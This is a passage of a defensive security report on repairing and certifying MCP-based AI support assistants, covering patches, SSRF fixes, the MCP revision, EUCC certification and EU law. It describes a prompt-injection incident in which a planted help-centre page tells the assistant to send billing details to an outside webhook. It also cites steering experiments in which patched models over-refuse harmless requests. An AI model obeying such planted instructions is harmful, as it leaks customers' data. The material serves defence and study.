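Updating a server can remove a known flaw from its code, but the update may be large and may not work. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 41 repairs to MCP servers. The average repair changed 203.6 lines across 3.3 files, though a few very large changes could have raised that average. Developers rewrote the unsafe code in 46.3 per cent of cases and cleaned the input in 41.5 per cent. In most of the others, they removed the feature or isolated the server. Four of the 41 flaws were still exploitable afterwards, so the company should repeat the reported attack against the updated server.

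Some updates fix a flaw only if the user also changes code or settings. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript software development kit (SDK), a library for building servers and clients, published five security advisories. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *MCP-SDK* that installing the new version isn't enough for three of them. One flaw could send a response meant for one client to another, and developers have to change their own code to fix it. Another let a server accept access tokens issued for a different service, and the fix requires a new setting. The flaws affect connections over HTTP, so servers that communicate only through standard input and output aren't affected.

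An update may also arrive late or never. The Git server's flaws, reported in June 2025, were not all fixed until December, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. Abandoned servers get no updates. Some suppliers decline to fix a flaw. The security company Akamai found an Alibaba MCP server that let anyone who could reach it search a document index without logging in. Alibaba classed the report as "not applicable" and left the code unchanged. A company using such a server has to repair its own copy, put a login in front of it, or stop using it.

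### Why a model patch differs from a code patch

An engineer can read the PDF library's length check and see that no overlong input gets past it. A language model has no equivalent line. For each possible next token i, the model calculates a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Since e^(zᵢ) is positive for any token score zᵢ, no token has a probability of exactly zero. Retraining adjusts the model's weights to lower the scores of unwanted tokens on the training examples. The software that picks tokens can ignore the least likely ones, but a new wording of the attack may raise the unwanted tokens' scores again. The model uses the same weights for everything else, so training it to ignore tracker comments could change how it explains an invoice.

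Suppose retraining cuts the leak's success rate from 8 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With 600 affected sessions a month, leaks would fall from 48 a month to three. A test of 300 runs would still have a 22 per cent chance of finding no leaks, and someone might wrongly conclude that the flaw was gone.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises the views of experts at a July 2022 workshop. They thought that patching a model might require expensive retraining, might not be feasible, and might worsen its performance on harmless inputs. A fix for one version might also not work on other versions that customers had adapted. They therefore expected organisations to leave systems with known flaws online and reduce the harm in other ways.

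The support company can't retrain a hosted model, so it can only switch to another version or provider. Switching replaces known weaknesses with less familiar ones and requires the full set of tests for a new answering model.

### Experiments on patched models

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) try to patch models without retraining them. They note that providers often release major updates only once or twice a year. As an alternative, they train a short sequence of vectors that the software places before every input to make the model answer more like a safer one. For Llama-2-7B, the patch is equivalent to 0.003 per cent of the model's parameters, so a supplier could distribute it quickly.

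The patch substantially reduced the toxicity of Llama-3-8B's output on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, while instructing the model to generate safe responses helped only a little. The patched model wrote about as fluently as the safer model. Installing the patch requires access to the model's internal input, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at side effects. They studied activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations as it runs, without changing its weights. They used it to try to make a model refuse a harmful request it had previously answered. For each of 50 such failures per model, they wrote 19 variations of the harmful request and ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. A classifier then judged whether the patched model refused each one.

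These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, as the measure of general ability:

| Steering method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 points |
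| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |

CAST barely changed the MMLU score, but the patched model refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. A company that checked only general ability would have missed these refusals. No method made any of the four models in the main experiment refuse every harmful request.

The side effects varied considerably. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful requests from 40.1 to 92.5 per cent and reduced answers to harmless requests by only 4.4 points, although the MMLU score fell by 4.9 points. The classifier agreed with human reviewers on 92.6 per cent of a sample, so its error rate is too low to explain the larger losses. But all four models were small, and a request that a model doesn't refuse may still get a poor answer.

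Neither experiment retrained a model to resist prompt injection, so the results don't show how large the side effects of retraining would be. They do suggest that after any model update, the company should test how the model handles harmless messages that resemble the attack, such as a genuine bug comment that mentions invoices or a customer asking which address to send a payment to.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

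In the NCSC post on prompt injection, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its special access on their behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is really asking. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably make that check. He therefore recommends limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model, and warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

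One simple limit he mentions came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. After reading a stranger's comment, the support assistant would have only a stranger's access and could no longer open customer records. This is stricter than the company's session rule, which lets the assistant open records after reading outside text as long as no data can leave. The stricter limit would stop the assistant from comparing an invoice with a known bug in the same session.

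Supporters of designs such as CaMeL and FIDES could reply that the model doesn't need to tell instructions from data. Parameterised queries keep malicious text from becoming a command without the database having to detect it, much as CaMeL sets the tool calls before the model reads any outside text.

This reply works for unauthorised actions, provided the host has no bugs and its labels are correct. It doesn't work for false answers, because the assistant has to use the comment's contents to answer the question. The comparison is also limited because a web form never needs to choose the database command, whereas a customer might reasonably ask the assistant to follow the repair steps on a bug page.

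The two positions are closer than they look. David C recommends the work behind CaMeL, and CaMeL's designers don't claim that the model becomes immune. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an assistant can do if strangers' text never chooses an action. It can do quite a lot with receipts and invoices, but perhaps very little if it has to handle arbitrary requests from an inbox.

David C also warns that AI applications could repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them. It declined only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. Parameterised queries existed for much of that time, which suggests that having a good repair doesn't ensure that developers will adopt it.

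### One flaw repaired five times

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Suppose a planted comment contains the address of the company's internal staff directory. The attacker can't open that page, but the server behind the web-page tool might be inside the company's network. If it is, and the model passes the address to the tool, the server fetches the directory and returns its contents.

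Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had each repaired this type of flaw in an MCP server by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five flaws. He had predicted in May that teams that shared no code or owner would keep making the mistake.

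JPMorgan's case shows why a repair in one place may not help elsewhere. Its server had two tools for fetching content, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that fetched any address it received. The bank had copied the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched a caller's address, so Amazon had no flaw to fix and no update from it would have protected the bank.

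Google's flaw is the best documented publicly. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* says that versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP toolbox cleaned the user's input but didn't properly control where a redirect could lead. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) says the record was published on 31 July, four weeks after Google reserved the number. Most accounts of the other repairs come from Mohiuddin. They show that the mistake recurs, but readers can't tell how common it is without knowing how many servers he examined. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that failures to check input dominated its collection of MCP flaws, but cautions that the collection is too limited to describe MCP software as a whole.

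A thorough repair has several parts:

1. Compare the requested site with a list of permitted sites.
2. Look up the site's numerical network address and reject internal addresses.
3. Connect to the address that passed the check, without looking it up again.
4. Repeat these checks for every redirect.

The third step prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain name points to a harmless address during the check and an internal one during the connection. Google's repair guards against this. A server can also implement the right checks incorrectly. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes a critical SSRF flaw (severity 9.2) in the address-checking functions of a different server, mcp-fetch-server. The flaw affects versions from 1.1.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.0.

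Developers don't always follow published security rules. Vulners' *CVE-2026-45609* records that a security package for Spring AI, a Java framework, lacked SSRF protections that MCP's own security documents required. Published fixes don't reach everyone either. When Laravel, a web framework, fixed an SSRF flaw in its AI package in September, the advisory had no CVE identifier. Barnes (2026) warns in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that scanners relying on those identifiers might miss it. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

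A safe fetching function in the official SDKs could spread the repair faster than separate advisories. OX Security and Anthropic had the same disagreement about shared code. But shared code would help only the developers who used it, and JPMorgan's team had a working check in the neighbouring tool.

The support company can test its own server without waiting for anyone. An internet draft by Mohiuddin describes a program that sends three probes: a harmless request to an outside site, a request that redirects to a forbidden address, and a request to the cloud metadata service, which may return access keys. Mohiuddin has tried the program only on purpose-built examples, so a clean result doesn't rule out the flaw, but a forbidden request that succeeds is clear evidence of it.

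### The July 2026 MCP revision

Some repairs belong in the protocol itself. The Model Context Protocol revision released on 28 July 2026 tightened the login process. A client must now check which authorization server issued a response, and can't reuse one server's credentials with another. An older client gets these protections only when its developers adopt the new version.

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now carries its own version and client details. Developers have to rewrite any code that relies on session identifiers before they can upgrade. The Roots, Sampling and Logging features will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't use them.

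According to the Agentic AI Foundation, there was no formal policy before this and breaking changes could arrive without warning, but now at least twelve months must pass between a feature's formal deprecation and its removal. The three features can't be removed before late July 2027, so the support company has time to schedule and test the work. But the delay also allows a feature to remain in use for a year after the maintainers have advised against it, and an outside operator may keep an old server running even longer. The inventory should therefore include each server's protocol version, and the company's host can refuse versions below a chosen minimum.

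The official SDKs for four languages supported the revision immediately. Products took longer, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still being rolled out. During such a transition, the company may have to run old and new versions side by side and test both.

The revision also creates new work for security teams. A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back later. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert this text may be able to use it. The billing server should check on every request that the handle belongs to the customer making the request. Gal Meiri, a researcher at Akamai, concludes that the revision eliminates some older flaws but leaves developers to build critical security boundaries.

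### A malicious document in the index

Suppose that on 3 October someone used a help-centre writer's stolen password to publish a page called "Refunds for duplicate charges". The page contained hidden instructions for the assistant to send the customer's billing details to an outside address through the webhook. The index built on 4 October included the page as six chunks. On 8 October, an engineer noticed failed webhook calls to an unfamiliar address. David C recommends watching for such failures, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

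The session rule didn't prevent this because the inventory listed help-centre pages as trusted. A session could therefore combine the page, the billing tool and the webhook.

Containment comes first and should take minutes. The host team switches off every tool that sends data out, ends open sessions, and pauses the job that copies help-centre pages into the index. An administrator locks the stolen account. Before anyone deletes anything, an investigator saves the page, its editing history, the six chunks and the logs. The logs show that 212 sessions retrieved part of the page and nine sent billing details. Any legal deadline for telling those nine customers may already be running.

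The company first deletes the malicious page from the help centre, because deleting only its chunks from the index would leave the original page in place. A reviewer then checks every other edit made from the stolen account, and the company rebuilds the index. If this was the only malicious page and nothing else has changed, the index shrinks from 18,204 chunks to 18,198.

Copies may remain elsewhere. The host might store answers to common questions, and the July revision lets MCP clients keep fetched documents for a period the server sets. The company should clear these caches immediately, whatever their expiry dates. Stored memory takes more work, because a conversation summary might repeat the malicious instruction in different words, which a search for the original text would miss. The company should therefore find everything the 212 sessions wrote, including customer notes, support tickets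 and wiki pages, and delete or review each item.

If any of those conversations went into a model's training data, the safest course is to return to a model trained before 3 October. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that training a model to forget something may remove the visible behaviour but leave an influence that reappears when someone rephrases the request.

The company replaces other credentials only after removing the page, because the page could leak new ones in the same way. These include the writer's password, the webhook's key, and any access tokens or handles that appeared in the affected conversations. Repairing the software doesn't invalidate a stolen credential. For example, the public vulnerability database OSV records a flaw (CVE-2026-16481) that made one tool in Google's MCP toolbox attach its access token to every request, whatever the destination. Anyone who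 received that token could have kept using it after an update, until it expired or someone revoked it.

Engineers first need to repair the cause, for example by restricting the webhook to fixed addresses and requiring a second writer to approve each new page. They then retest by putting the malicious page back into a separate copy of the application, where the host should block the planted request every time. If they test only the clean index, the attack will fail because the page is missing, and the next malicious page may still work.

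The tools can return in stages, starting with 100 sessions. A fault that affects one session in 50 has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in this stage, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10 per cent chance. A staged return is therefore good at finding broken receipts but can't replace the security tests.

The company also needs a safe version to fall back on. Release 2026-10-05.2 contains the poisoned index, so an ordinary rollback would bring the page back. Engineers should mark that release as withdrawn and combine its software with the clean index in a new release.

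| Step | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|
| Containment | A test message is refused, and the logs show no outbound messages after the switch-off |
| Removal from the index | Searches by page identifier, digest and text find nothing, and the questions that used to retrieve the page now retrieve others |
| Caches and stored memory | Each store has a deletion record, and someone has reviewed or deleted everything the 212 sessions wrote |
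| Credential replacement | Every old credential fails when an engineer tries it |
| Retesting | The host blocks the planted request, and the regression set passes |
| Staged return | The planned number of sessions finish with no unexplained outbound message |
| Rollback | A rehearsal restores the service without restoring the page |

### Repairs that come undone

A deleted page can return at the next synchronisation if someone deleted it only from the index, or if an administrator later restored its source from a backup. The synchronisation job should check a list of blocked page identifiers and digests before adding anything. An attacker can evade both checks by publishing a slightly different page under a new name, so the company should also search for distinctive phrases. It should keep the incident open until at least one full synchronisation has run without restoring the page.

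Other repairs fail in less obvious ways:

| Failure | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| The company installs a new server version but the old process keeps running | Compare the running server's digest with the inventory |
| Engineers fix one tool but leave the same mistake in another | Search the code for every function that fetches an address |
| An update needs a new setting that nobody applied | Repeat the original attack after updating |
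| A scanner reports no problem because the flaw has no CVE identifier | Subscribe to suppliers' own advisories |
| Someone switches a tool back on after customers complain, before the permanent repair is ready | Give each compensating control an owner, and require a passed test before removing it |

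## Certifying a product whose parts keep changing

A business customer may want proof that the support assistant won't send its invoices to strangers. The customer can't repeat the company's tests, so it asks for a certificate from an independent body. A security certificate covers a named product, within a defined boundary, against stated threats. It is based on an examination of a certain depth and applies as of a certain date.

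Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a place for each of these. The EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, uses the standard and has applied since February 2025:

| Part of the claim | How the EUCC records it | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, with the version of each evaluated component | Host program, release 2026-11-02.1 |
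| Boundary | The "target of evaluation", which may be all or part of the product | Host and tool permissions, without the answering model |
| Threats | The "security target", a document that sets out the security problem and requirements | Planted comments that try to extract invoices |
| Depth | A level from 1 to 5 for the analysis of vulnerabilities | Level 2 |
| Date | Issue and expiry dates, normally no more than five years apart | November 2026 to November 2027 |

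The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets out the scheme's rules, doesn't let suppliers certify themselves. A supplier may advertise a certificate only for the scope it covers, and every product it sells under the certificate must be "strictly identical" to the certified one. A smart card can meet that condition for years, but the assistant would stop meeting it after a single page edit if its boundary included the help-centre pages.

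The EUCC certifies products, so it would suit the host program if the company sold that program for customers to run themselves. The assistant could probably reach level 3 at most, because levels 4 and 5 are normally open only to smart cards, hardware in protective casings and a few other listed products.

### How soon a certificate goes out of date

Suppose each of the assistant's 17 components (the five parts with several versions and the 12 tools) changes every 30 days on average, independently and at random. Changes then arrive at a combined rate of 17/30 a day. The average wait for the first one is 30/17, or about 1.8 days, and a year brings 17 × 365/30, or about 207. The chance that nothing has changed after t days is:

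e^(−17t/30)

The chance that the product's configuration is still unchanged is 57 per cent after one day and 2 per cent after a week. If evaluators needed six months to examine one exact configuration, the product would change about 103 times before they finished.

The 30-day figure is an assumption. Writers edit the help centre far more often, while a pinned library may stay the same for a year. Even if each component changed only every 180 days, the first change would come after about 11 days on average. Real changes also tend to arrive together, since one supplier may update several tools in an afternoon. This reduces the number of interruptions but leaves the same number of changes to examine.

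If the company pinned everything it could and released updates once a month, a certificate for one release would stay accurate for up to a month. Urgent fixes would shorten that, as would any change a supplier made without changing the component's name. Certification bodies and regulators have developed several ways to make a certificate last longer.

### Certifying the parts and then the whole

In composite evaluation, a laboratory examines one component, and a later evaluation of a product built on that component reuses the results. Conference slides by Slegers show how this works for payment and travel cards, which stack small programs on a software platform, a cryptographic library and a chip. A platform that has passed its own evaluation can serve several applications and customers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists this as one of the original aims of composite evaluation.

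The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) sets out the procedure that European certification bodies developed, mainly for smart cards:

1. A laboratory evaluates the base component. It also writes a restricted report for later evaluators to reuse.
2. A certification body certifies the base component.
3. The developer of the next layer receives the base component's security target, user guidance and certification report. The developer doesn't receive the restricted report, which may contain trade secrets.
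4. The laboratory that evaluates the combined product does receive that report. It checks that the new layer suits the base component's design, then tests the combined product and tries to break it.
5. A certification body reviews the results and certifies the combined product. Its report lists every earlier report that the laboratory reused.

The fourth step makes this more than a collection of separate certificates. If the Git server's guidance had warned against running it alongside anything that could write to a repository's settings, an evaluator could have caught the conflict with the Filesystem server. But someone would have had to foresee the danger to write that warning.

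Laboratories can reuse a restricted report for at most 18 months, and in a chain of products the oldest report sets the deadline. Suppose a laboratory issues the report on a chip in January 2026 and the report on its library in December 2026. The evaluators of a payment program that uses both must submit their results by July 2027, only seven months after the library's report. If a major new attack appears in the meantime, the certification body can require a fresh assessment of the chip. Slegers lists such dependencies between projects as the drawback of the method.

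ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025) is the corresponding document for the EUCC. Under that scheme, if a potential vulnerability in a certified component affects a composite product, the component's certificate holder must tell the holders of dependent certificates. This would help the support company, which now may learn of a flaw in a tool only from a public advisory.

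The method suits the assistant less well than a smart card, because each layer of the card relies on the security of the layer beneath, while the assistant's 12 tools are not layered. Even if all 12 had certificates, the evaluator would still have to examine the paths between them. The base component also needs a valid certificate, normally at an assurance level at least as high as the one sought for the whole product, but the answering model in the example inventory retires after a year.

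The model may not need a certificate. The host's session rule holds whatever the model does, so the company can leave the model outside the boundary. The parts that the host relies on for security, such as the login system and the sandbox, are better candidates for composite evaluation.

### Sorting changes into minor and major

Assurance continuity is the procedure for keeping a security certificate valid after the certified product changes. The Common Criteria Development Board's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes the basic steps. Later versions have replaced it. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) bases Sweden's current procedure on version 3.1 and keeps the 2021 document's two routes for a changed product.

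The developer first analyses the change, runs regression tests and updates the evidence from the original evaluation. It then sends the certification body an impact analysis report, which describes the change and its effect on assurance. The certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. For a minor change, it publishes a short maintenance report and the existing certificate covers the new version. For a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing the earlier results that still apply. If the product passes, it gets a new certificate.

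The EUCC defined the two classes in an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). A change is minor if it doesn't adversely affect the assurance that the certificate expresses, and major if it may. The class therefore depends on what the certificate claims. If the claim is that strangers' text can't make the assistant send out customer data, the classes might be:

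| Change | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the user guide | Minor | Editorial |
| Replace the answering model, which is outside the boundary | Minor | The host applies the same rules to every model |
| Let the webhook send to any address | Major | Gives data a new way out |
| Repair a bug in the session rule | Major | Resolves an exploitable vulnerability |
| Widen 20 permissions slightly over a year | Possibly major | The combined effect may be large |

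A certificate that also promised accurate answers would make the second change major.

The last row describes a risk in any scheme that judges changes one at a time. Each new site on the web-page tool's approved list may look harmless, but the twentieth might forward requests to an attacker. IPA, which runs Japan's certification scheme, therefore asks developers to compare each version with both the previous version and the originally certified product.

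Maintenance doesn't renew a certificate. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* states that approval leaves the expiry date unchanged. Maintenance also provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation, because it covers only changes to the product. CCDB describes a separate procedure for those attacks, called re-assessment, in which a laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on an unchanged product. Re-assessment matters more for the assistant than for most software, because people constantly find new wordings for prompt injections.

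### Fast routes for patches

The European Commission's amendment lists repairing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This is sound because a repair to security code can introduce a new mistake, but it means the most urgent updates need the most examination.

The EUCC therefore lets a supplier have its patching procedure examined during the original certification. The supplier can then apply three kinds of patch without waiting, and has five working days to take the next step:

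| Patch | What the supplier does within five working days |
|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the boundary | Reports it to the certification body, and the certificate stays as it is |
| Makes a minor change that the procedure describes in advance | Submits it to the laboratory for review |
| Repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Submits it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, but may release it in parallel |

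A patch that makes a major change to fix a newly found but less serious vulnerability has no fast route and goes through the ordinary review. The company could install it immediately, but the patched version wouldn't be certified until the review ended. A customer whose contract requires the certified version might therefore get the fix for a critical flaw sooner than for a moderate one.

ISO/IEC TS 9569, an extension to Common Criteria (ISO, 2023), also concentrates on the patching process. Evaluators examine the initial product and the manufacturer's procedures, but the specification doesn't require tests of the final, patched product. A good result is therefore evidence that the manufacturer knows how to develop and deliver a patch, but not that any particular patch works. Each certification scheme decides how to implement the specification's options.

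### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, because their makers often want to retrain the models after sale. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. For AI software, the plan has three parts:

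1. A description of the specific changes that the maker expects to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The maker can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, the maker of software that looks for lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 90 per cent of the nodules in a separate test set. The maker couldn't use that plan to add a test for heart disease.

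This is closer to what the support company needs than the other Common Criteria procedures, because the regulator approves a range of versions and the method for staying within it. The EUCC allows something similar on a small scale, for minor changes that a patching procedure describes in advance. It also lets a certification body certify a series of products built on the same functional basis, which might cover versions of the assistant with different tools.

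A plan for the assistant would have to cover changes the company didn't choose. A device maker usually decides when to retrain its own model, but a provider might change the answering model without telling the company. The plan could require the company to switch to an earlier release, or another model that has passed the tests, whenever the daily check confirms such a change.

Accuracy can also decline gradually. If the plan let each new model score one percentage point lower than the last on billing questions, accuracy could fall 12 points over 12 monthly updates without a failed test. The pass mark should therefore be based on the originally approved version's score. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck, as repeating a failed test does.

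### Continuous evidence instead of a yearly audit

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. Its older route relies on long written descriptions of security controls, monthly vulnerability scans and a yearly assessment. FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, replaces much of the written description with key security indicators. These are short statements about a service's security that the provider must support with evidence, from automated checks where possible. The provider keeps repeating the checks and shares the results in a form that software can read. An independent assessor examines whether the checks measure what the provider claims.

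FedRAMP's 2025 rules on significant changes also sort changes by size. Providers don't have to announce routine, recurring ones. They report "adaptive" changes afterwards and give advance notice of "transformative" ones. For the assistant, the nightly index update would probably be routine, a new filter version adaptive, and a move to another model provider transformative.

The gain in speed is large. A change made on a random day waits six months on average for a yearly audit but only 12 hours for a daily check. The company already has several suitable checks from its inventory and testing work:

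- The host refuses every forbidden tool set.
- Every tool definition matches its recorded digest.
- The model that encodes questions matches the one that built the index.
- The rate at which the model follows a fixed set of planted comments hasn't risen.

But none of these checks would reliably have caught the wrong label on the web-page tool, so someone still has to check the record for errors from time to time. This is a reason to keep an outside assessor, who can spend less time reading descriptions of controls and more time looking for mistakes in the checks.

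Frequent checks also raise false alarms. Running 20 independent checks a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm on about 67 days a year. If every alarm suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore suspensions.

### A certificate scope for the assistant

The company could combine these methods in one scope. This example uses invented values:

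```
product: support assistant host, release 2026-11-02.1
issued: 2 November 2026
expires: 1 November 2027

claim: a stranger's text cannot make the assistant send a customer's
  records or invoices to another customer or an outsider
attacker: can post comments, send email and upload files
not covered: false answers, dishonest staff, theft from a supplier
inside the boundary: host program, tool list, labels, permissions, logs
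outside the boundary: models, filter, system prompt, documents,
  suppliers' servers
examination: review of host code, all 4,096 tool sets,
  ten days of attacks by testers who know the design

fixed restrictions
  no session reads outside text, reads private data and sends data out
  records and billing tools return only the current customer's data
  internal wiki stays off in customer sessions
  email goes only to the address on the customer's account
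  webhook and web-page tool reach only approved addresses
  chat window loads nothing from addresses the model supplies

permitted changes, with required tests
  help-centre page: second writer's approval, nightly index test
  answering model: dated snapshots only, full regression set,
    fresh attack search
  embedding model: index check, retrieval and access tests
  filter or system prompt: full regression set
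  tool server: same address, definition and permissions,
    sandbox run, attacks through its output

changes that need re-examination first
  new tool, wider permission, new tool address or definition,
  any edit to the fixed restrictions

events that suspend the certificate
  customer data reaches an outsider through the assistant
  host accepts a forbidden tool set
  changed tool stays on for more than 24 hours without review
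  required tests are more than seven days late
```

The company's claim covers what the host prevents, because the company can't guarantee what the model will do. Under the EUCC, the certification body must withdraw the certificate if the supplier finds a vulnerability that it can't remedy and that attackers of the assumed strength could exploit. If the company had claimed that its model ignores planted instructions, a single comment whose instructions the model followed might have been enough to lose the certificate.

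The scope also makes the number of changes manageable. Of the 207 changes a year, about 61 are to the five parts with several versions, and the company could make all of these after the listed tests. The other 146 are to the 12 tools. If nine in ten of those leave the tool's address, definition and permissions unchanged, only about 15 changes a year need re-examination before the company makes them. That is still more than one a month, so the company would probably group them into quarterly releases and, until each release, keep the old versions or leave the affected tools off.

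A one-year term is much shorter than the EUCC's usual maximum of five years. The answering model will be retired in June 2027, so it will be replaced at least once before the certificate expires, under the rules for permitted changes. The annual renewal should include a new search for attacks, because maintenance under Common Criteria would never require one.

The EUCC allows a certification body to suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, which the national authority can extend to a year in total. During that time, the supplier must stop advertising the product as certified and must tell purchasers about the suspension and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would create a security risk. A suspension doesn't switch the product off, so the company's host still needs its own way to disable a tool within minutes.

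### What a buyer can rely on

A certificate gives a buyer commitments that are hard to get from a sales presentation. Under the EUCC, the supplier must publish a way to report vulnerabilities and must analyse the ones it hears about. If a flaw probably affects the product's conformity, the supplier must send the certification body a report. It must also keep its records for five years after the certificate expires, which helps if a theft is discovered late. A written boundary makes clear when responsibility for a tool falls outside the certificate.

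A supplier could also use the boundary to avoid difficult questions, by leaving every risky tool outside it and earning a certificate for a small, low-risk program that no customer uses on its own. The amended EUCC rules help careful readers by requiring the published report to list the evaluated components, their versions and the settings that the evaluators tested. The report must also describe threats that the product doesn't counter, if a potential user would need to know about them. But someone choosing between two products may see only the certification mark.

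Outside supervision is fairly light. National authorities must check at least 4 per cent of EUCC certificates each year. At that minimum rate, random selection would give a certificate about an 18 per cent chance of being checked over five years. Authorities select by risk, so an unusual AI product might have a higher chance.

Critics can fairly say that certification rewards paperwork. A team that spends a week on an impact analysis report has a week less to look for flaws, and a good patching procedure can still produce a bad patch. The Common Criteria documents describe how to examine products but don't measure whether certified products suffer fewer attacks. Some of the paperwork, though, is the inventory, change log and test record that the company needs anyway. The laboratory's fees would still be a noticeable expense for a small supplier.

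The objection about delay is strongest where a contract or regulator requires the certified version. There, a buyer should ask before signing whether the certificate includes a patching procedure, and write into the contract that urgent security fixes may be installed before re-evaluation ends. The buyer must also compare its own configuration with the certified one. If its engineers connect a thirteenth tool to the assistant, the certificate no longer describes the system they are running, even though the supplier has changed nothing.

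## Which laws and standards apply, and what they require after a change

A company can decide not to seek a certificate, but some of the duties described so far are also becoming law. For each law or standard, the support company needs to know whether it covers the model, the assembled application or the company itself, what it requires the company to do about vulnerabilities, and which changes require a new assessment.

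Two EU laws matter most. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use, with separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. In December 2026, only part of each law applies:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI Act duties for makers of general-purpose models |
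| 11 September 2026 | CRA duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other CRA duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU postponed both high-risk dates in the summer of 2026.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant

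The CRA covers "products with digital elements", and in July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on what that term means. The guidance is non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, so a court could disagree with it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that, under the guidance, the CRA covers an app that users download and install but generally not one that they use only through a web browser.

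The support assistant is probably outside the CRA if customers reach it only through a chat window on the company's website. The law could cover the assistant if the company built it into a desktop program. Remote software counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software's design and the product would lose a function without it. CMS, another law firm, gives the example of a cloud service that lets an app control a smart thermostat.

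The answering model is harder to classify. An outside provider designed it for many customers, so the company probably isn't responsible for its design. The model might still be a third-party component, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code. A model's weights are numbers, and the company never receives them, so the model may not fit that definition. The help-centre pages are almost certainly not software, but a planted page can do as much damage as a faulty library.

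If the company starts selling the assistant as a program that customers install on their own servers, it becomes the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted most of the parts. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness of the product, so the invoice leak qualifies even though no single tool is faulty. The CVE rules are less clear about whether such a leak qualifies.

The number of products is less clear. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the guidance treats software variants as distinct products if they differ in their components, configurations or enabled functions. A basic edition without email and a full edition with it would therefore be two products. If every choice of tools counted as a separate product, the host's rules would permit 4,096 − 2,520 = 1,576 products, even with the same model. The Commission presumably didn't intend to count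 switches inside one program this way, but the wording is ambiguous. Manufacturers may reuse a risk assessment across a product family only if the differences between products don't affect security, and differences between tool sets often do.

### Duties for vulnerabilities and components

From December 2027, the company would have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly, publish details of fixed flaws and have a policy for receiving reports. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also review whether new threats require new tests, which for the assistant means adding new attack texts.

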